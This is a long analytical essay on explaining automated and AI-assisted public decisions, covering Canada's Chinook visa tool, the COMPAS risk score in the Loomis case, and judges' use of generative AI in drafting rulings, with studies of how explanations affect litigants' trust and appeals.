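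A judge with the note and the file can find a contradiction between them, a central point the officer never answered, or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The judge can't see how long the officer spent on the application, whether she opened the study plan, or whether she had reached a view before picking the sentences. In *Khosravi*, Grammond thought the notes suggested that the officer had looked at a few selected facts and ticked the boxes that matched them. The department had processed the application with Chinook, but he said he did not know whether the tool had caused the problem.

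Suppose two officers each refuse a student whose study plan is vague. The first reads the plan twice and finds it unconvincing. The second sees the student's age and last diploma in a spreadsheet and never opens the plan. Both select the same standard sentence for the refusal note. A judge would probably uphold both refusals, since the file supports the note. If the plan had been detailed and persuasive, the judge would probably quash both, even though one officer had read it. Judicial review therefore tests whether the note justifies the refusal. It is a much weaker test of whether the note faithfully explains how the officer decided, so it fails applicants with ordinary files that nobody looked at.

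The officer wrote that Ocran's documents did not show sufficient or available funds, but gave no figures. Little worked out that two years in Calgary would cost about C$58,000. Her uncle had about C$25,000 in cash and C$90,000 in a registered investment account, which was harder to draw on. Little concluded that the officer "must have considered" the cost of her education. The officer may have done the same calculation, but the note would have read the same if they had not.

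Judges limit this kind of help. At the *Safarian* hearing, the government's lawyer pointed out that the duties in Safarian's CV matched, almost word for word, those in his employer's letter about his promised promotion. The officer might therefore have thought that the MBA would not change his job. Grammond refused to consider this, because the officer had not mentioned it and the letter could be read another way. But ignoring reasons offered later can't stop an officer from selecting, when she makes the decision, a reason that played no part in it.

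The spreadsheets might show slightly more, such as which facts the officer had in front of her, but IRCC does not keep them. In *Ocran* the department asked Justice Little to decide whether the court record was deficient without them, but he declined because the two sides had no dispute about the spreadsheets. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes *Ocran* as a test case in which IRCC sought but did not get judicial approval for its use of Chinook.

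The question arose again in *Mehrara* (2024), another study permit case. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, report that Justice Battista did not need the deleted material, because the mismatch between the reasons and the evidence was enough to set the refusal aside. He cautioned, however, that systematic deletion may not be best practice, particularly where risk indicators are present. IRCC responds that any indicators appear in the notes in its main database.

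### Complaining about the software

Applicants who challenge Chinook itself have mostly lost. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, argued that artificial intelligence had helped to decide his case. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which IRCC would dispute, but held that this made no difference, because an officer had made the decision and the question was whether it was reasonable. The officer had written a note specific to the application, objecting that the business plan named no potential clients, underestimated an engineer's salary and left out a warehouse.

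IRCC cites the ruling to argue that the use of Chinook is irrelevant. Karas and Asadi read it more narrowly. They think a general objection to the tool is not enough, but an applicant can still succeed by connecting the tool to a particular error, such as the officer overlooking evidence. Their reading seems better, though that connection is hard to show when the department has deleted the spreadsheet. It may be getting harder, since Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that *Pjetracaj*, a Chinook case from 2025, may point to a new standard of "clear evidence" for claims about the use of AI.

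Applicants do better when they show what the officer failed to answer, without raising the software. In *Kashefi* (2024), Justice William Pentney found an officer's reasons "simply too generic" to meet the standard in *Vavilov*, according to An Adjudicator's Toolkit's *Summertime and the adjudicating is easy?*. Singh's *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence* (2026) reports that the Federal Court set aside a refusal because the officer did not meaningfully address what the applicant had submitted.

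Only people who can pay to go to court can use this route. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper critical of the department, calls the cost prohibitive and argues that Chinook undermines individual assessment. Even the applicants who won in *Khosravi* and *Safarian* got only a new decision from another officer. A standard sentence that would fail judicial review can therefore stand in many cases because nobody challenges it in court.

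### Notes that arrive with the letter

Until recently, refused applicants often did not see the officer's note unless they asked for it. Ocran's letter gave four bare headings, including "travel history" and "purpose of visit to Canada". Haghshenas complained that he had received no notes with his letter, and Brown told him it was up to him to request them.

IRCC has sent the notes with most refusals of temporary applications since 29 July 2025 and of permanent residence applications since 26 May 2026. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* lists some exceptions, including humanitarian applications, and warns that the department may remove sensitive passages. It advises anyone who goes to court to state that they have not received reasons, even if they have the notes, so that the Court can request the complete version.

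Giving applicants the officer's notes sooner is an improvement and takes little work. Khosravi could have seen from the note that the officer had overlooked the hotel, and could have mentioned it in the first line of a new application. Ocran could have compared her letter, which gave her travel history as a ground for refusal, with the note, where the officer wrote only that it was not a significant point in her favour. The same kind of contradiction helped CK in Vienna. But a standard sentence does not become more informative because it arrives sooner. When the policy began, a university official told The PIE News' *Canada* (2025) that it was not yet clear how IRCC would carry it out.

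### Somebody else's job

In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working at McMaster University. Powell (2026) describes the refusal in an advice column for prospective immigrants. The refusal letter said that her job duties, which it described as including wiring control circuits and building robot panels, did not match the occupation she had applied under. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the *Toronto Star*'s report that the letter carried a disclaimer about generative AI. According to the disclaimer, the department had used it to support the processing of the application, an officer had verified all the generated content, and AI had not made or recommended the decision. The newspaper believed this was the first refusal in which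 the department had explicitly referred to such use.

In this case, unlike the Chinook cases, the evidence that AI was used comes from the department's own statement. That statement doesn't show where the wrong duties came from. Her lawyer believes the AI made them up, which is plausible, but they could also have come from another person's file, and in either case the officer's check failed to catch them.

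The department's other statements are hard to reconcile. In November 2024 it told Parliament that it used no "external" generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). The 2025 briefing note ruled out using generative AI tools to support decisions, without the qualifier "external". In July 2026 IRCC told Jagannathan that officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application. The same month it confirmed to Alota, in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, that it uses AI and advanced analytics for tasks including "generating officer summaries". Perhaps IRCC regards a summary as a step before the decision. If so, it could truthfully say that AI did not make the decision even when an officer wrongly refused someone because of an error in a summary.

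Other errors are weaker evidence that a machine wrote the text. In *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (November 2026) reported that a judge thought a refugee adjudicator's reliance on a "phantom" citation undermined the decision. Language models often invent citations, but people garble them too, so the mistake alone does not show who or what wrote the passage.

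Wider use of generated text would make it harder for judges to tell whether an officer considered the file. They have treated specific wording as a sign that the officer did, and generic wording as a warning. A language model can mention the hotel in northern Iran, the MBA and the tour company whether or not an officer has read about them. Adé could tell that something had gone wrong because the details were false. If they had been true, neither she nor a judge could have told from the letter whether the officer had relied on them.

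## Explaining a secret risk score used in sentencing

Some American judges have sentenced people with help from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. Neither the judges nor the defendants could see its formula, whereas Chinook's workings are fairly easy to understand because it prints stored sentences from a spreadsheet. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998.

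A judge choosing between prison and probation has to guess whether the defendant will reoffend, often from little more than intuition. A score based on many past cases could show that a defendant who seems alarming resembles people who seldom reoffend. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that risk scores have already reduced costs, racial disparity and imprisonment in some places. Explaining the score would also let the defendant point out a wrong entry and let the judge see whether the score added anything to the criminal record she had already read.

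### What Eric Loomis could see

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, on a scale of one to ten, for his risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent one. All three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

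Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the case reached the state's Supreme Court. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, writes that besides the bars, he could see a list of 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, such as 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could not see how the program turned answers into scores, because the developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the program only compared each person with others of the same sex.

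He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by the behaviour of a group and that it took his sex into account.

The court ruled against Loomis on every point in July 2016. On accuracy, Bradley wrote that Loomis could check the 21 answers and could argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. These options are of limited use while the formula is secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after an input error on his COMPAS form. He noticed the error only afterwards. He could point to the wrong answer, but without the formula he couldn't show that it had affected his score, and the decision stood.

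### Considering a score without relying on it

Under the ruling, a judge may consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of probation, or assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision. She must not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. These limits are hard to apply in practice, since a judge who finds that a man can't live safely in the community has more or less decided to imprison him.

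The court also required every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to carry a written notice of these limits and five warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS gives minority offenders high scores disproportionately often.
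- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need regular checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All of this is worth knowing, but none of it helps a judge decide what to do with a score of eight out of ten, because she learns that the score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much.

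Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge satisfied the court on this. He said at a later hearing that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, but nobody can test what sentence he would have given without seeing the chart. As with the Canadian visa notes, the court could check whether his reasons justified the decision, but it could hardly check whether he had actually based the decision on them.

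The judge said the score had reinforced what he already thought, but whether it could do so depends on the formula. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted against Loomis. If so, the chart may mostly have repeated the same evidence. If the score came mainly from something else, such as Loomis's age, the judge would have needed to know that too.

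### Two questions about race

While the court was considering the case, the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what happened over the next two years. Of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. For violent crime the figure was only 20%. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but its errors differed. It wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders at twice the rate for white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants.

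Northpointe disputed the analysis in a technical reply, defending COMPAS by a different standard, predictive parity, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Rudin and colleagues point out that the competing definitions of fairness are largely incompatible, so each side could be right by its own definition.

That argument concerns outcomes, and error rates can't show whether race, or a proxy for it, went into the calculation. Rudin and colleagues showed this with a rule that uses only age: it predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under, and no arrest for anyone older. Among defendants who were not arrested in that time, the rule wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than white defendants, because black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age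 of 27 against 33. The gap for COMPAS was wider, though other differences between the groups might account for the rest. None of this makes unequal errors acceptable, since someone jailed because of a false alarm is harmed even if age, not race, caused it.

Larson and colleagues also tried to answer the question about inputs. They fitted a statistical model to the COMPAS scores and found that being black was still associated with a higher score after they accounted for age, sex and criminal history. They couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, so they examined their own model, which gave similar results. Computer scientists call this a surrogate model.

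### Ninety-six matches out of a hundred

An imitation can match nearly all the scores and still be wrong about where they came from. Suppose a secret program scores people only by age. It gives 20-year-olds 8 points, 30-year-olds 3 and 40-year-olds 2. Outsiders have the scores of 100 defendants, along with their ages and addresses, and they arrive at this formula:

> Score = 14 − 0.3 × age − 2 if the person lives in a village

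| Defendants | Secret score | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 from the city, aged 20 | 8 | 14 − 6 = 8 |
| 30 from the city, aged 40 | 2 | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| 36 from villages, aged 30 | 3 | 14 − 9 − 2 = 3 |
| 4 from the city, aged 30 | 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |

The formula gives the right score for 96 people out of 100. It implies that living in the city adds 2 points, but the secret program doesn't use addresses. The outsiders wrongly assumed that every year of age counts the same. The score drops by 5 points between the ages of 20 and 30 and by only 1 point in the next ten years. Including the address in the formula makes up the difference because nearly all the 30-year-olds happen to live in villages. The four people in the last row reveal the mistake, since they live in the city but have the same age and score as the villagers. Someone satisfied with 96% accuracy could easily dismiss these four as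 noise.

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica made the same kind of mistake by assuming that age had a straight-line effect, as Northpointe's own documents did. They checked this against the lowest score at each age in Broward County. These scores often belonged to people with no criminal record, for whom age should have been almost the only factor. If the effect were a straight line, the lowest scores would have fallen by the same amount with each year of age. On the raw scale behind the one-to-ten score, they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. If this reconstruction is right, the developer's published explanation of its product was misleading.

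They then subtracted the part of the score that seemed to come from age and tried to predict the remainder, once with race among the inputs and once without. Including race reduced the typical error of their best model only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Their own argument limits that conclusion. They argued that an accurate imitation that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does, so an equally accurate one without race can't settle the question either. Adding race also reduced the error slightly in every comparison they reported. They lacked the answers to COMPAS's 12 questions about education and work and its 10 about substance abuse, which they thought were closely related to race. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could check their hypotheses.

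*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* states that later work did not validate ProPublica's findings. This seems fair for the claim about inputs but too sweeping for the unequal error rates, which Rudin and colleagues also found. The exact figures need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an error in the datasets ProPublica built to measure reoffending within two years.

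Secrecy also makes it hard to spot a wrong score. One man in the Broward data had 40 prior charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, and a violence score of one out of ten. An outsider can't tell whether a clerk mistyped something. A defendant facing a kidnapping charge also scored one, but this wasn't an error, because he had no prior charges and COMPAS leaves out the current charge. A judge who didn't know this might think the score had taken the alleged kidnapping into account.

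### Two facts in place of 137

Northpointe could defend its secrecy by arguing that companies won't pay for research that competitors can copy. The defence is stronger if the secret formula predicts better than a public one. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. In her separate opinion in the Loomis case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts about a prisoner did as well as COMPAS.

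According to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel and Farid also recruited 462 people online and gave them seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex, the charge and earlier offences. These people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, and with much the same racial bias.

This second result has held up less well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. Scientific American reported that the earlier researchers contested this. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to replace scores with unaided judgment, but it matters much less for secrecy, because the two-input formula is also an algorithm and is simple enough for a court to publish in full.

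The comparison doesn't show how COMPAS calculates its scores, because two formulas can be right equally often for different reasons and about different people. It also doesn't cover the other half of the product, which assesses whether an offender needs help with housing, work or drugs. But it suggests that, at least in Broward County, courts would have lost very little accuracy in predicting new crimes by insisting on a formula that defendants could read. Rudin and colleagues add that academics have been willing to build such formulas at no cost to the courts, so the argument about paying for research is weak here too.

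### Standards made case by case

Deeks (2019) argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that judges should demand explanations of algorithms in the cases before them. Each ruling would settle what sort of explanation one use of an algorithm requires, and later judges would follow or adjust it. Over time, the rulings would form a "common law of xAI". Deeks says judges should ask whether an explanation helps expose errors and bias and suits the people who have to use it. For example, a sentencing judge may want to know how the developer built and tested the whole model, while a defendant may only need to know whether one fewer arrest would have changed his score.

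Having judges require explanations case by case has several advantages over a statute. Judges work from concrete facts and can move in small steps as the technology changes, although their rulings will be harder to predict at first. Developers who expect judges to ask for explanations will have a reason to build systems that provide them. Public officials would also gain a say in choices that private companies have mostly made on their own. Judges have their own motives to ask, since they must justify their sentences and don't want a higher court to overturn them.

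Deeks suggests that when an algorithm is a trade secret, the judge could examine it in private, or an independent expert could do so under a confidentiality agreement. She also suggests building a surrogate model, which would help explain the score without revealing the formula. The example of the hundred defendants above shows the danger of relying on a surrogate. A man could spend his whole hearing contesting the effect of his address when the real program had never used it, and everyone in the room would trust the surrogate because its results so often matched the program's.

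She also describes rerunning the real program with one input changed, which avoids this problem. Northpointe could have entered the correct answer for Rodríguez and reported the new score without revealing any weights. A company might reasonably limit the number of runs, since an opponent could reconstruct much of the formula from enough of them. But the parole board could have learned from one run whether the error mattered, without needing any mathematics to understand the result.

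Most questions about a score are harder than that, and judges may be unable to test the answers they get. Abrahamson wrote that the Wisconsin court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked, but the lawyers could tell them little. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down without giving a reason. Bradley cited studies for and against COMPAS and added that the court could not judge their reliability. The judges developed a standard from the facts in front of them, which led to five warnings about the score but did not produce an explanation of it.

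Deeks recognises that courts may doubt their ability to understand such evidence, but she thinks judges are well placed to set the standards precisely because they aren't experts in machine learning. She is probably right that they would insist on explanations an ordinary person can follow. However, Northpointe's published account of how age counted was easy to follow, and researchers needed data on thousands of people to find that it was probably wrong. A judge working alone would have had no reason to doubt it. Abrahamson's remedies were to accept more briefs from outsiders, including the developer, whose financial interest the court could bear in mind, and to make sentencing judges put a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Both would help, though neither would show the formula to someone able to check it.

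By 2019 some jurisdictions had begun to move away from secret scores. Deeks reports that about 40 had adopted or were introducing the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial release tool whose risk factors and formula are public. A defendant who finds an error in the information used to score him can work out himself how it affected the result.

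## Court rulings prepared with AI, and how litigants react to explanations

A judge who receives a COMPAS score still has to write her own reasons for the sentence. A language model can write those as well, and the attraction is that it saves time. More than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting in England and Wales at the end of 2025, according to HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*. In Texas, the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez timed himself writing 130 pages of findings and conclusions, released the order, and then had an AI tool draft findings of fact. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that his results point to large time savings, provided that somebody checks the facts. Litigants would benefit from quicker rulings, and possibly from fuller reasons, since an overworked judge tends to write short ones.

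Judges and their staff have used AI to summarise case papers and draft reasons for rulings. Some have told the litigants about it, and what a court says about its use of AI affects whether people want to appeal.

### Summarising the papers

In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal wrote in a tax case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), "I have used AI in the production of this decision." The case involved eleven appeals about tax on offshore trusts, worth some £15 million, but he was deciding only whether the tax authority, HMRC, had to hand over more documents. He ordered HMRC to search again and to disclose most of what the taxpayers wanted. He explained that he used AI mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he described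 the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

The case McNall chose was suitable because both sides had argued in writing, there were no witnesses, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The April 2025 guidance for judges, then in force, required them to use a private tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they reach through their own secure accounts.

A summary can still mislead by leaving something out. McNall doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents for 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. If a summary had omitted those documents, every sentence in it could have been accurate, and a judge who relied on it might have thought the search good enough. She would then have written careful and sincere reasons for a conclusion that the file did not support. This probably did not happen to McNall, who says he considered the parties' papers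 and their enclosures. But a judge with forty such files might only check the summary for errors, which would not reveal omissions.

McNall also quotes the UK tribunals' test, under which it must be clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that the judge has exercised independent judgment. As with judicial review of the Canadian visa notes, the weakness is that the main evidence is the text. McNall's account of what he delegated adds information that a fair reading can't supply. He gave it voluntarily, noting that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work.

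### Arguments added to a finished decision

In January 2023 Judge Juan Manuel Padilla García in Cartagena, Colombia, upheld a ruling in favour of an autistic boy whose mother had asked his health insurer to waive its charges and pay for his transport to therapy. Padilla asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers into his judgment. He wrote that the aim was "to optimize the time spent drafting judgements", according to the translation in PC Gamer's *A Colombian Judge claims to have used ChatGPT*.

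Colombia's Constitutional Court took up the case partly to find out whether Padilla or ChatGPT had decided it. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the judges concluded that Padilla had. Before turning to ChatGPT, he had set out his position, the constitutional rules and a precedent, and had held that the charges were a barrier to the boy's care. The Court therefore found no breach of due process and left most of the ruling in place, but it widened the boy's right to transport. It also criticised Padilla for disclosing too little about the tool and for how he had checked its answers. The Court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura to publicise the ruling to every court in the country. According to the Consejo's guide to the case (2024), some of the information Padilla included was not entirely accurate.

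The Court upheld the ruling because it considered the ChatGPT passages irrelevant to the result. If Padilla had decided before using ChatGPT, those passages cannot be part of a faithful explanation of his decision. They may be a justification for it, though the Court doubted their value even as a justification. It warned that a tool with no special knowledge of Colombian law could leave judges with more to check and with superfluous arguments. The insurer's lawyers could have spent days rebutting a paragraph that had no effect on the decision.

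It is also hard to be sure that Padilla reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The Court's summary relies on the order in which he set out his judgment, but a judge who asked ChatGPT at the start could still put its answers at the end. Some of Padilla's questions were about how the case might be resolved. The Court has since barred judges from asking general-purpose tools such questions. Colombian judges may use these tools to correct or summarise text under supervision, or ask them descriptive questions, but may not have them interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or give the reasons.

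### Two orders withdrawn

Two US federal judges issued faulty rulings in the summer of 2025 after their staff used AI. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case. A clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to FedScoop, the rulings contained misquotations and referred to parties who were not in the cases. Lawyers for the defendants pointed out the mistakes, and both judges withdrew the rulings.

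The judges confirmed the use of AI in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them about it. In nearly identical accounts, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) said that somebody had filed an early draft without the usual review. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings.

Wingate added that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and were not errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment". This is somewhat reassuring about the result, but it also means that an order can contain false statements that did not affect the outcome, and that readers cannot tell these from the statements that did.

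Neals now has a written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, pending permanent national rules, although the federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges to use and experiment with the tools. Wingate has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of every case cited. These measures should catch invented cases, but are less likely to catch a correctly cited draft whose reasoning no judge has thought through.

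### A ruling that won't write

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they can't justify the result they wanted. The argument that writing reasons disciplines judges depends on such cases, in which the judge would otherwise have made the wrong ruling.

A judge might want to find for a tenant who moved out of a flat early because the tenant is likeable and the landlord has been rude to everyone in court. The lease lets a tenant leave early only after giving written notice, but this tenant telephoned. When the judge writes that he "gave notice as the lease requires", she sees that it isn't true. She then has to find a rule that excuses him or change her mind, because she can't give the landlord's rudeness as a reason in her judgment.

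If she asks a language model for reasons to find in the tenant's favour, she might get this:

> The notice clause exists so that the landlord can look for a new tenant. The landlord knew on 3 May that the flat would be empty. The tenant's call therefore did everything the clause was meant to do.

A judge who dislikes a landlord might ask a model to write the reasons for a ruling she has already decided on. The draft reads well, and parts of it might be good law. But she doesn't get stuck on a weak point, as she might have if she had written the reasons herself. She may still notice the problem as she reads, but she is reading a finished argument for the result she already wanted. She also didn't tell the model that she dislikes the landlord, so its reasons leave that out, and she never has to find out whether she could justify the ruling without it.

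A well-argued AI draft is weaker evidence for a result if the model could argue equally well for the opposite one. Oisin Suttle and a colleague, Lillis, ran a related test, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes. They extracted the facts and legal issues from appeals in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which real judges had disagreed, then had AI advocates argue for opposite results before an AI judge. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). This probably overstates how far good drafting would move a human judge in an ordinary case, because the researchers chose cases with arguments on both sides and the judge was an AI. But it suggests that a judge in a close case could get a persuasive draft for whichever side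 she asked for.

The same ability could help an undecided judge. She could ask for the best case for the landlord and the best case for the tenant, and try to answer both. If she could not answer the point about written notice, she would have discovered the same weakness in her reasoning as if she had written the reasons herself. Colombia's rule against asking general-purpose tools how to resolve a case might well forbid this, even though it seems safer than asking for reasons for one side only. She could also write her own reasons first and then ask a model for objections. In Judge Rodriguez's experiment, the AI draft came after the judge's own, so the judge still had to work through the reasons in writing, but as a working method this would save no time.

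### The clerk's draft

Defenders of AI drafting can point out that many judges already revise first drafts written by clerks, and that nobody considers those rulings improper. At a discussion of the Cartagena case, reported by Universidad Externado de Colombia (2025), one speaker said that human judges also make mistakes and can "hallucinate" with a theory. In his view, a judge who signs something without looking at it might as well have taken it from ChatGPT.

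He is right about that judge, but when a clerk drafts, someone still has to work through the file and find the words. If the clerk gets stuck, she can tell the judge that she can't write reasons that support the ruling. A model told to argue for the tenant will usually produce that argument, although questioning it may reveal the difficulty. The American cases add the worry that the clerk may also delegate the drafting. If a clerk generates a draft and the judge signs it after a quick look, neither has tried to write the reasons.

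Much therefore depends on how judges revise. A judge who checks each step against the file and rewrites what she can't defend will probably find the gap about the notice, though later than she otherwise would have. It is unclear how many judges would do this. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review that concentrates on risk scores in criminal cases, found substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice. The evidence so far suggests that such advice has at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That is mildly reassuring, but a judge has to do more to remove a bad paragraph from a draft than to ignore a score.

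A judge can use a machine-written draft and still keep the discipline of writing if she works out the steps herself beforehand or seriously tests the case for the other side. Picking a result and asking the tool for reasons to support it is the quickest way to use it, but this removes that discipline, and the finished judgment may look the same either way.

### What courts tell litigants about the AI

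Colombia's Constitutional Court says judges who use AI must tell the parties so. They must also explain why they are competent to use it, why they needed it, and what the tool can and can't do. Finally, they must disclose the data they used and its place in the decision. The Court found Padilla's disclosure incomplete even though he had printed his questions and the answers. McNall printed neither his prompts nor the summaries, but he still told the parties more than UK judges usually have to.

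Under the Colombian requirements, a judge's account of reasons that involve AI must be understandable, complete, specific and "convincing". The last requirement is odd, because completeness and detail help the losing side check the account, but a convincing account may discourage it from trying. The requirement of competence will be hard to meet in many courts. In a 2024 UNESCO survey reported by HackerNoon, 44% of people working in judicial systems had used AI tools, but only 9% had received any training or information about them.

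Other people in court may face stricter duties to disclose their use of AI than judges do. In March 2026 Ireland's Court of Appeal said that litigants should tell the court and their opponents when they have used AI. The journalist Gemma O'Doherty, who had no lawyer, had cited cases that did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Court dismisses Gemma O'Doherty's bid for strikeout of defamation case* (2026). A UK tribunal ordered HMRC to reveal whether it had used AI in rejecting claims for research tax credits, after a man became suspicious of the uniform wording of its letters (Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*). A judge's use of AI affects the parties at least as much as a litigant's does, because the judge's text decides the case.

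The usual argument for disclosing a court's use of AI is that it lets people object. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that if AI output supports a judicial decision, the process behind it must be transparent and open to challenge, and calls an appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. But an explanation of how the court used AI might also persuade the losing side that it has no reason to object.

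### Losing a case in an experiment

Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that they had lost a court case and that AI had assisted with the decision. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked. Another learned how it had reached its recommendation in the case. The third group received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, gives these averages on a seven-point scale:

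| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations clearly made people more willing to accept a defeat, but still not very willing. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, its midpoint was 4, so even people who received an explanation leaned towards appealing.

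The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger feeling of fair treatment. Respect was the largest part of this feeling, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Many losing litigants feel that nobody listened to them, and a court that explains its decision may actually be treating them better, as well as appearing to.

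People can feel respected without having understood much. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small pilot, found that people's ratings of how fair a procedure was correlated strongly with their trust in whoever had made the decision (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). The fairness ratings correlated only weakly with how understandable people found the explanation (0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance in that sample). If trust comes mainly from feeling respected, a courteous but false explanation might produce nearly as much trust as a true one.

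An account of how the AI reached its recommendation also lowered the intention to appeal, by 0.93 points, and a description of how the AI worked lowered it by 0.80 points. If true, that description might reasonably make someone think that mistakes are rare, but as the press release presents it, it didn't tell people what had counted against them. A person deciding whether to appeal needs to know about her own case. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that the people an AI system makes decisions about need justifications as well as a description of the system.

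### Fewer appeals, but whose?

A fall in appeals can be good for litigants. Appeals cost money and take months, and someone who understands why she lost may decide not to pursue a hopeless one, which is how the authority function of reasons should work. Courts would also have more time for other cases.

Giving up harms litigants who should have won. The mistakes in the two American rulings came to light because lawyers for the other side questioned what they read.

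An average can't distinguish these outcomes. Imagine 100 people who have lost their cases, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 60 of them appeal. With explanations, only 45 do, but there is more than one way to get to 45:

| | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanations help people judge their chances | 30 | 15 | 45 |
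| Explanations only reassure people | 36 | 9 | 45 |

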